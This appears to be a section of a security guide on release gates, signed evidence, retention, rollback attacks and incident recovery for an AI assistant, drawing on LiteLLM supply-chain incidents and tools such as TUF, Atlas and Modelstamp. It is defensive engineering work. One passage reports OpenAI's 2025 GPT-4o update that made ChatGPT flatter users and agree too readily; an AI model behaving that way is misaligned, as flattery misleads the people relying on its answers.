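Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared this gate with two simpler ones in nine scenarios that should have stopped a release. One released a version if it passed every test the planner had scheduled. The other checked that each required test had a signed pass and that the release named the current policy. It did not check who had signed the pass or which version the pass was for.

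| Scenario | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result for an older dataset | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Result from another deployment | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Failing result edited after signing | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| Model team signs its own pass | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Expired result | Stopped | Released | Stopped |
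| Policy changed before the release | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| High-risk system declared as low-risk | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Required test never run | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| Change to something the policy doesn't list for the test | Released | Released | Released |

The researchers designed both the gate and the scenarios, so the score of eight out of nine shows that the logic works as intended but doesn't measure how well the gate would withstand an inventive attacker. The gate is also fast enough for practical use. Checking nine records on a laptop took less than half a millisecond in nearly all runs, and checking 1,000 took about 45 milliseconds.

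The design assumes that nobody has stolen an executor's signing key, that executors report what they measured, and that the gate's code and the active policy are safe. As with the cluster's admission rules, an attacker who can edit the policy could authorize another signer and meet every condition. The gate therefore defends well against careless or impatient colleagues, but against an outsider only while the policy and keys remain secure. Recording the policy's digest with each decision would at least show which releases were affected.

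### A replay of 714 public pipelines

No gate can catch a result that depends on a file missing from the policy's list. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often such lists are incomplete in public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for running machine-learning pipelines. A DVC project lists the files and settings that each stage depends on, and DVC reruns a stage only if something on the list has changed.

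They replayed 38,083 commits from 714 projects and used a program to trace which code and settings each stage really used. Each stage stood in for a test whose result a company might reuse. They then compared several rules for deciding what to run again:

| Rule | Stages run again | Commits with an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the project's list | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
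| Add the code that each stage imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Run everything after a change to an unlisted file | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Following the lists saved more than four-fifths of the work. In 3.3% of commits, however, DVC would have reused at least one result after the code or settings that produced it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The problem was worst in the stages that evaluate models, where 4.9% of reused results were out of date, and release decisions depend on the results of these stages.

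The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes would plausibly have altered the result, which suggests a serious problem in about 1.2% of commits. One of the 14 rewrote the system prompt for AI agents in a benchmark, and the old score would have stayed on file for agents that now had different instructions.

Rerunning the stages to confirm this gave a usable comparison in only three of 40 cases, and the output differed in one of those. Most of the other cases could not be run from the public files, often because a data file or package was missing.

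The percentages probably don't apply to commercial pipelines, because many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments and most commits are not releases. But gaps also appeared outside hobby projects, and the true rate in the public projects could be higher because the tracing program misses some dependencies.

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the pipeline that estimates home values for property tax. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file did not list the scripts its stages ran. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The statistics that depend on this line measure whether assessments are fair across cheap and expensive homes. DVC would have kept the statistics from before the correction, and a gate that relied on the DVC file's list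 would have accepted them.

In the replay, results were outdated in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added the scripts to its list, and in none of the 141 afterwards. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla inferred this from the published files and did not observe which statistics the office used.

The company can also find gaps by rerunning a random sample of reused tests and comparing the results. If it reruns 10% of them, the chance that a gap goes unnoticed in n affected releases is 0.9^n, which is still 35% after ten releases. In the replay, rerunning 10% and adding each missing file when it was found reduced the number of commits with outdated results by at most 22%, while adding all imported code from the start reduced it by 87%. A mismatch is better treated as a sign that the whole list is unreliable.

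For the customer assistant, a safety test pass should apply only to the weights, chat template, system prompt, filter thresholds and serving image that were tested. If the policy omits the system prompt, last month's pass remains valid after somebody rewrites the prompt. Rerunning the test after changes to the software environment seems worth the extra work, since a driver or library update can change a model's answers.

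### Who produces the evidence

A gate that assumes honest executors needs some reason to believe them. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use hardware for this. Their system runs each stage of a model's life, from preparing data to deployment, in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a machine that keeps its memory isolated from whoever operates the machine and can prove which software it is running. A stage works like this:

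1. A program hashes every dataset and model that enters the stage and compares the hashes with known good values.
2. The stage runs inside the protected environment.
3. The program hashes the output and signs a record of the stage with a key that the protected environment generated.
4. The record includes the hashes of the records for the inputs, so a reader can follow the chain back to the original data.
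5. The record goes into an append-only log, which the researchers built by extending Rekor.

If a cloud provider secretly altered the training data between two stages, the hashes would not match. The gate by Mukhopadhyay and Nalla would not detect a provider that falsified its own measurements. Atlas still relies on the log operator, who keeps the known good values, and on whoever checks the records. It can also produce an accurate record of a training run that used poisoned data from the start.

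In preliminary tests on two small language models, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%. The researchers work for Intel, whose processors provide the protected environment. Atlas secured the transfer of data between the main processor and the graphics processor, but it still had limited support for proving what happens on the graphics processor. That is a large gap for a model like the example company's, because nearly all of its training takes place there.

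Vandendriessche and colleagues object that special hardware ties users to particular machines and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from such environments. Their own system, AIBoMGen, relies on the training platform to produce the evidence instead. Developers submit data, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes everything and signs the record. Only the platform can write to the store. Developers can't run their own code because it could falsify the record, so the prototype handles only a few preset kinds of training.

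| Design | Who produces the record | Whom or what readers must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate | An authorized executor for each test | Executors, their keys, the gate and the policy | Dependencies missing from the policy |
| Atlas | Software in protected hardware | The hardware, the log's operator and the verifiers | Limited coverage of graphics processors |
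| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's operator | Little freedom for developers |

The example company trains and tests on machines it controls, so a separate test service with its own signing key would probably improve its evidence more than new hardware would. The people who train the model should not be able to change the service or use its key. Hardware records become more attractive if the company pays an outside provider to train the model and can't inspect the provider's work.

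### Storage, copies and retention

Release administrators should be able to add evidence but not delete it. Many storage services offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. The locked storage should be in an account with different administrators, because the storage owner may still be able to shorten the lock for future files or stop new records from arriving.

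If a locked test record contains a customer's question, the company may be unable to delete it when the customer asks. The company can encrypt the personal parts of each record with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be removed. The digest in the log stays valid because the encrypted bytes don't change.

Keeping a copy with another organisation protects the evidence from someone who controls all the company's accounts. The other organisation doesn't need to see the evidence. If the company sends it the log's root hash every hour (768 bytes a day), the company can't rewrite records more than an hour old without being caught. The root hash can't restore a deleted record, so the company also needs a full copy somewhere, encrypted if an outsider holds it.

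Run records have to be copied promptly. The LiteLLM attacker erased them about 15 minutes after the malicious version appeared, so a nightly copy would have been too late. The program that copies the records should also not be able to change existing copies, or an attacker could use it to damage both the originals and the copies.

Retention periods should reflect how long an attack can stay hidden. The key that led to LiteLLM's October release had leaked on 27 May. On 21 October, a company that kept its audit logs for 90 days would have had no logs from before 23 July. A sensible minimum for release evidence is the time the version is in use or available for rollback, plus a year or two for complaints and audits.

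If each of the example company's 20 daily deployments produces a megabyte of evidence, a year's records take up 7.3 GB. The model files take up far more space, about 3.4 TB a year if the company keeps two new versions a month at 140 GB each. They are worth keeping because a digest identifies a model file only for someone who still has the file, and an investigator needs the weights to repeat a test. The company should also keep the old public keys and policies, since a later reader can't verify a signature or judge a decision without them.

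Once or twice a year, the company should test whether the copy is good enough to reconstruct an incident. Somebody outside the release team picks a version from several months ago and, with access only to the copy, tries to answer these questions:

- Which commit, build platform and dependencies produced it?
- Which tests did it pass, with what scores, and on which exact files?
- Who approved it, and under which policy?
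- When did it start and stop serving customers, and on which machines?

The copy is incomplete if the person has to ask a release engineer or log in to the original store. To make the exercise harder, a colleague can first remove one record and alter another in a duplicate of the copy, without saying which ones.

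## Rollback targets and recovery

After a bad release, the company needs a working assistant long before anyone finishes working out what went wrong. The quickest remedy is usually to return to the rollback target, an earlier version of the system. Engineers in a hurry tend to skip the usual tests and approvals because that version has already passed them. But someone may have published a flaw in it since it passed, with enough detail for an attacker to exploit.

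Rolling back software even a short way can remove many security fixes. In their August 2026 update, Dholakia and Jaffer counted 79 security fixes to LiteLLM in one month, though many were precautions rather than fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. LiteLLM adds fixes only to its last four minor release lines and recommends upgrading from any version more than a month old. A rollback target from the spring would therefore have stopped receiving fixes by August.

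Version 1.83.6 of the LiteLLM gateway has a flaw that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that any user with a valid key for the gateway, even one with few rights, could run commands on its host. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.7. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a second flaw could remove the need for a key, although nobody has confirmed that attackers combined the two. An attacker who can roll a gateway back to 1.83.6 would already have public descriptions of both flaws to work from.

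### Four attacks on the way back

| Attack | What the attacker does | How it shows | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback attack | Delivers an old signed version in place of the current one | Servers report an unexpected version, but the signature is valid | A minimum version |
| Freeze attack | Hides updates so that a system stays on an old version | No updates arrive, which can look like a quiet week | An expiry date on the list of current versions |
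| Destruction of the saved version | Deletes or damages the copy that engineers would return to | Perhaps not until someone needs it | A second copy with different administrators; regular test restores |
| Forced rollback | Makes a sound version look faulty, so that the company withdraws it | Errors, followed by a rollback that the company ordered | Independent measurements; a minimum version |

An attacker can combine these attacks by deleting the last good version and then making the new one fail. The on-call engineer then has to choose between the failing version and one with a known vulnerability.

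False error counts can force a rollback, as the section on telemetry explained, but so can a real fault elsewhere in the system. LiteLLM's incident reports from April 2026 describe gateways that froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, when their database became unreachable. Kubernetes got no response to its health checks and killed the gateways. If a company rolls back automatically after failed health checks, anyone who can interrupt the database could force a sound version out of service. Before rolling back, the company should test whether the older version fails under the same conditions, because if it does, a rollback won't help.

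Software can also silently fall back to old data. On 27 January 2026, for example, somebody merged a badly formatted entry into LiteLLM's public list of model prices, and gateways switched to an older copy stored with the software. The only effect was about 20 minutes of missing cost figures for some newer models. The same behaviour would be dangerous for a list of blocked users or revoked keys, because an attacker could restore the old list by damaging the new one. A program that falls back to old data should raise an alert and refuse a copy older than a set limit.

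### A minimum version

Suppose the example company has released three versions of its assistant, all with valid signatures. Version 12 has a published flaw that exposes account details, version 13 is sound, and version 14, now in production, gives customers wrong refund amounts. The company needs to be able to roll back to version 13 while preventing anyone from rolling back to version 12.

| Rule | Return to version 13 | Return to version 12 |
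|---|---|---|
| Accept any valid signature | Allowed | Allowed |
| Never go backwards | Blocked | Blocked |
| Accept version 13 or later | Allowed | Blocked |

A ban on rollbacks stops the attacker but also leaves the company with version 14 until it can build version 15. LiteLLM's customers needed to roll back in September 2026 because, under certain conditions, version 1.100.0 used more and more memory until the operating system killed it. One customer's gateways crashed dozens of times between 7 and 9 September. Version 1.99.1 did not have the fault, but a customer who could not roll back would have had to wait for 1.100.1 on 9 September or try a pre-release version.

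A minimum version doesn't keep out version 14, which is above the minimum. The company therefore also has to block that version's digest:

admit = valid signature AND version ≥ 13 AND digest not blocked

The version number has to be part of the signed data. If the cluster reads it from a tag, an attacker can label the version 12 image "13".

The company should keep the minimum version number outside the registry and require a second approval to raise or lower it. An attacker who lowers it to 12 can bring back the flaw, and one who raises it to 99 can stop every version from starting.

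Choosing the number takes some research, because different flaws have different fixed versions. These are some of the flaws and malicious releases that an operator of a LiteLLM gateway would have to consider, mostly from LiteLLM's security posts:

| Version | What a return to it would reopen |
|---|---|
| Before 1.83.0 | A login bypass in gateways that use a particular login method, off by default |
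| 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | An injection flaw in the database query that checks API keys |
| 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | The malware from March 2026 |
| Before 1.83.7 | The command flaw that attackers are using |
| Before 1.84.0 | A login bypass through a forged web address, in some setups |
| 1.107.0 | The malware from October 2026 |

A minimum version of 1.84.0 covers every row except the last, which needs a block on 1.107.0. But LiteLLM versions 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2 later strengthened the fix for the forged-address flaw. Raising the minimum to 1.84.3 would still allow 1.85.0 and 1.85.1, which have higher numbers but lack the stronger fix. Software with several maintained release lines therefore needs a minimum for each line.

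A check for tampering can't replace the minimum version. After LiteLLM checked its earlier releases in March, with a review by the outside firm Veria Labs, it published a list of verified versions, according to Dholakia and Jaff. The list gave customers versions that were safe to return to at the time, but the versions just before the malicious ones are in the range affected by the injection flaw, which became public later. A company therefore has to recheck its rollback target whenever a new flaw becomes public, as well as when it saves the target.

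### Lists that are numbered and expire

The Update Framework (TUF), discussed in the section on signing, solves the same problem for software that updates itself. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues set out its design in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). In the current specification, each signed list has an expiry date and its own version number, separate from those of the software it names.

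The example company's lists might look like this:

| List number | Versions that servers may install | Reason for the new list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 13 | Release of version 13 |
| 41 | 13 | A flaw in version 12 becomes public |
| 42 | 13 and 14 | Release of version 14 |
| 43 | 13 | Version 14 turns out to be bad |

A server that last received list 42 will accept list 43 and install version 13, because the list number goes up even though the software goes back one version. If an attacker instead sends list 40 to make the server install version 12, the server refuses the list because 40 is lower than 42, even though the signature is genuine.

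Even with numbered lists, an attacker who controls the connection can carry out a freeze attack by continuing to send list 42. TUF limits this with the short statement signed with the timestamp key. If each statement is valid for one day, the attacker can hide list 43 for at most a day before the server detects that its statement has expired. The server should then raise an alarm, since it can no longer confirm that its version is current.

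A newly installed server has no record of earlier lists, so it can't tell from the number alone that list 40 is old. The expired statement still reveals the attack, unless the list is less than a day out of date. The company can close most of this gap by including a recent list with each new server.

If the statements expire after a day and the service that signs them is down for longer than that, servers will refuse every update, including an urgent return to version 13. A compromise such as three days gives engineers a weekend to repair the service but lets an attacker hide a security fix for longer.

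### Modelstamp and the replayed model

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tests a model check that has no such numbering. Modelstamp is a small Python library that saves a manifest next to each model, recording the model's digest and the versions of Python and some installed packages. It can protect the manifest with a message authentication code, which only someone with a shared secret key can compute. Before loading the model, Modelstamp checks this code, then the digest, then the software environment.

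The evaluation included eight attempts to mislead the check:

| What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|
| The model, but not the manifest | Rejected |
| The digest in an unprotected manifest | Rejected |
| A protected pair, replaced with an unprotected one | Rejected |
| A protected pair, replaced with one made with an unknown key | Rejected |
| The model and its unprotected manifest together | Accepted |
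| The model's description in an unprotected manifest | Accepted |
| A protected pair, replaced by someone who has the shared key | Accepted |
| A protected pair, replaced with an older valid one | Accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design. The tests used simple Python objects, so they confirm how the check works but don't estimate how many real attacks it would stop.

The last row is a rollback attack. Both files are genuine and belong together, so neither a digest nor an authentication code can detect the attack. An ordinary public-key signature would have the same weakness. Dhekne suggests several possible additions that Modelstamp lacks, including a trusted record of the current version, a counter that can only go up, and an outside transparency log.

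In the benchmark, Modelstamp hashed a 1 GiB file in 3.3 seconds. At that rate, verifying the example company's 140 GB model would delay a rollback by roughly seven minutes, or longer if the disk can't keep up. If the machine has no copy, downloading the model could add more than half an hour. Keeping version 13 on some of the serving machines would avoid the download, but the company would also have to protect those copies.

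### Everything that has to return together

Suppose engineers move the weights back to version 13 and leave everything else at version 14:

| Part left at version 14 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered fragments that the model reads | The same number stands for a different piece of text, and answers become confused |
| Chat template | It marks the customer's question in a way that version 13 never learned |
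| System prompt | It mentions a tool that version 13 can't use |
| Filter thresholds | The company loosened them because version 14 was more careful with account details |
| Model server | A new default setting changes the answers |

The filter thresholds are the most worrying rollback target, because the assistant would reveal more than before while still giving customers fluent answers. Every file could still have a valid signature. The weights and the five parts in the table can each be at version 13 or 14, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the company has probably tested only two of them.

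Dhekne's other tests show why a check of the model file can't detect such a mismatch. In 14 trials, a program saved a model in one software environment and checked it in another. Ten trials changed a package that the model depended on, and Modelstamp named the right package each time, although the model's digest was the same. In the other four, it correctly reported no relevant change. By default, it only warns about a difference and then loads the model. It tracks just nine packages, mostly for statistics and conventional machine learning, and does not cover graphics drivers, so the example company would need a longer list.

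A change that reaches only some parts of a system can cause an outage even without an attacker. On 23 February 2026, LiteLLM gateways that reloaded their model list added a new Anthropic model but did not update a second list, which they used for access rules. For about three hours, customers whose rules allowed all Anthropic models could not use the new one.

Engineers can change some parts of a live model faster than others, as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows. The update had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage and began rolling back to the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. During a gradual rollback, a prompt written to restrain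 the newer model may also reach users already back on the older one, so engineers need to test it with both.

The safest approach is to give each release one signed list with the digests of all its parts, and to have servers select a release only through a pointer to its list. Moving the pointer from version 14 to version 13 then switches all the parts on each server at once. Engineers also have to consider the data that version 14 has written. Version 13 may not be able to read conversations saved in a new format, and it can't reuse text that version 14 has processed and cached.

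### The order of recovery

A return to version 13 is enough if version 14 was merely faulty. If an attacker produced version 14, the company also has to recover the systems that built and approved it. It rarely knows at first how many of them the attacker reached. A sensible order is:

1. **Evidence.** Copy audit logs, build records and the malicious files to storage outside the attacker's reach.
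2. **Identities.** Cut off every account that might be compromised, and rebuild access from one that is known to be safe.
3. **Policy.** Compare the rules with a trusted copy and remove any new signers, exemptions or login rules.
4. **Keys.** Create new signing keys and replace the other credentials that the release process uses.
5. **Builder.** Set up new build machines from trusted sources instead of cleaning the old ones.
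6. **Registry.** Point every name back to approved bytes and check the stored files against digests kept elsewhere.
7. **Released versions.** Verify or rebuild the versions that customers need, block the malicious ones and raise the minimum version if necessary.

Each step relies on the ones before it. If the company creates a new signing key while the attacker still has an owner's login, the attacker may be able to use the new key as easily as the old one. Aqua Security ran a similar risk when it replaced Trivy's credentials in March. A clean build machine is also of little use if an altered policy can send it to the wrong source code.

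Preserving evidence shouldn't delay containment. While one engineer copies the logs, another can stop new releases and block the malicious files. Blocking is better than deleting at this stage because it protects users while keeping the files for investigators. In March, PyPI first quarantined LiteLLM's two malicious packages and deleted them later that day.

Replacing credentials can be the slowest part of recovery. If a company has 300 credentials and each takes ten minutes to replace and test, the work takes 50 hours. The company should start with credentials that can change permissions or publish software, then replace those for cloud accounts and paid AI models. Some credentials will belong to automated jobs that nobody remembers, and revoking these credentials will cause small outages for days.

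### LiteLLM after October 2026

LiteLLM followed much of this order after the October attack. It removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and treated every credential as stolen. The remaining account became extremely important, so a company should decide in advance which account it would keep and avoid using that account on everyday computers.

By 23 October, two days after the attack, Jensen and Wang were confident that LiteLLM could safely issue a release by the end of the day, while it was still revoking credentials across its internal systems and suppliers. Their confidence was reasonable if the release process had new credentials and the remaining old ones couldn't reach it, which only LiteLLM can judge.

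LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key the same day. On 30 October it added the new key's fingerprint, a short value for checking that a key is the right one, to its incident post. It also reported that GitHub now showed the key-change commit as verified. Customers need this confirmation promptly after an attack, preferably through a channel the attacker never controlled, because an attacker could announce a false key in the same way.

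The new key also complicated rollback. LiteLLM had told users to return to version 1.106.2, which it had released before the key change. A customer who immediately stopped trusting the old key might have blocked that version, unless LiteLLM had re-signed it. The customer could have kept it available by approving its exact digest, without trusting anything else signed with the old key.

LiteLLM switched to keyless signing on 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker never needed to copy the key. A customer's signature check now has to accept the new signing identity for current releases, and the October key for slightly older ones as long as the customer might roll back to them.

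In a later post, *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM's security director, chief executive and chief technology officer examined why the measures taken after March did not prevent the October release and committed to further changes.

LiteLLM is also changing how it publishes fixes. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, LiteLLM (2026) argues that with AI agents, a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint" before users have upgraded. It therefore plans to deliver fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry first and publish them later. This should help customers with access to the registry, but everyone else will unknowingly run the flawed version for longer. Rollbacks will also be harder to judge, since vulnerability databases won't list a flaw that is still secret. Customers who receive a private fix should raise their minimum version at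 once, even if LiteLLM hasn't yet explained the flaw.

### What a clean reinstall leaves behind

Someone who installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 could replace it with 1.106.2 in a few minutes, but the attacker would still have the credentials that the malware had already sent. Those credentials work from any computer until someone revokes them.

Stolen data can also remain in circulation for months. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that the company was breached, but attackers could still use any password in it that remained valid in August, five months after the malicious packages disappeared from PyPI.

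The malware may also remain after the package is removed. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM told users to stop a background process and delete the startup files, and warned that a machine with none of the listed files could still be infected. That is a good reason to rebuild the machine completely.

If an engineer changes a password on the infected machine, the malware may collect the new one. She should instead disconnect the machine, keep a copy of its disk for investigators, and revoke its credentials from a different computer without waiting for the rebuild. The rebuilt machine should then receive new credentials, and the old ones should never be restored from a backup.
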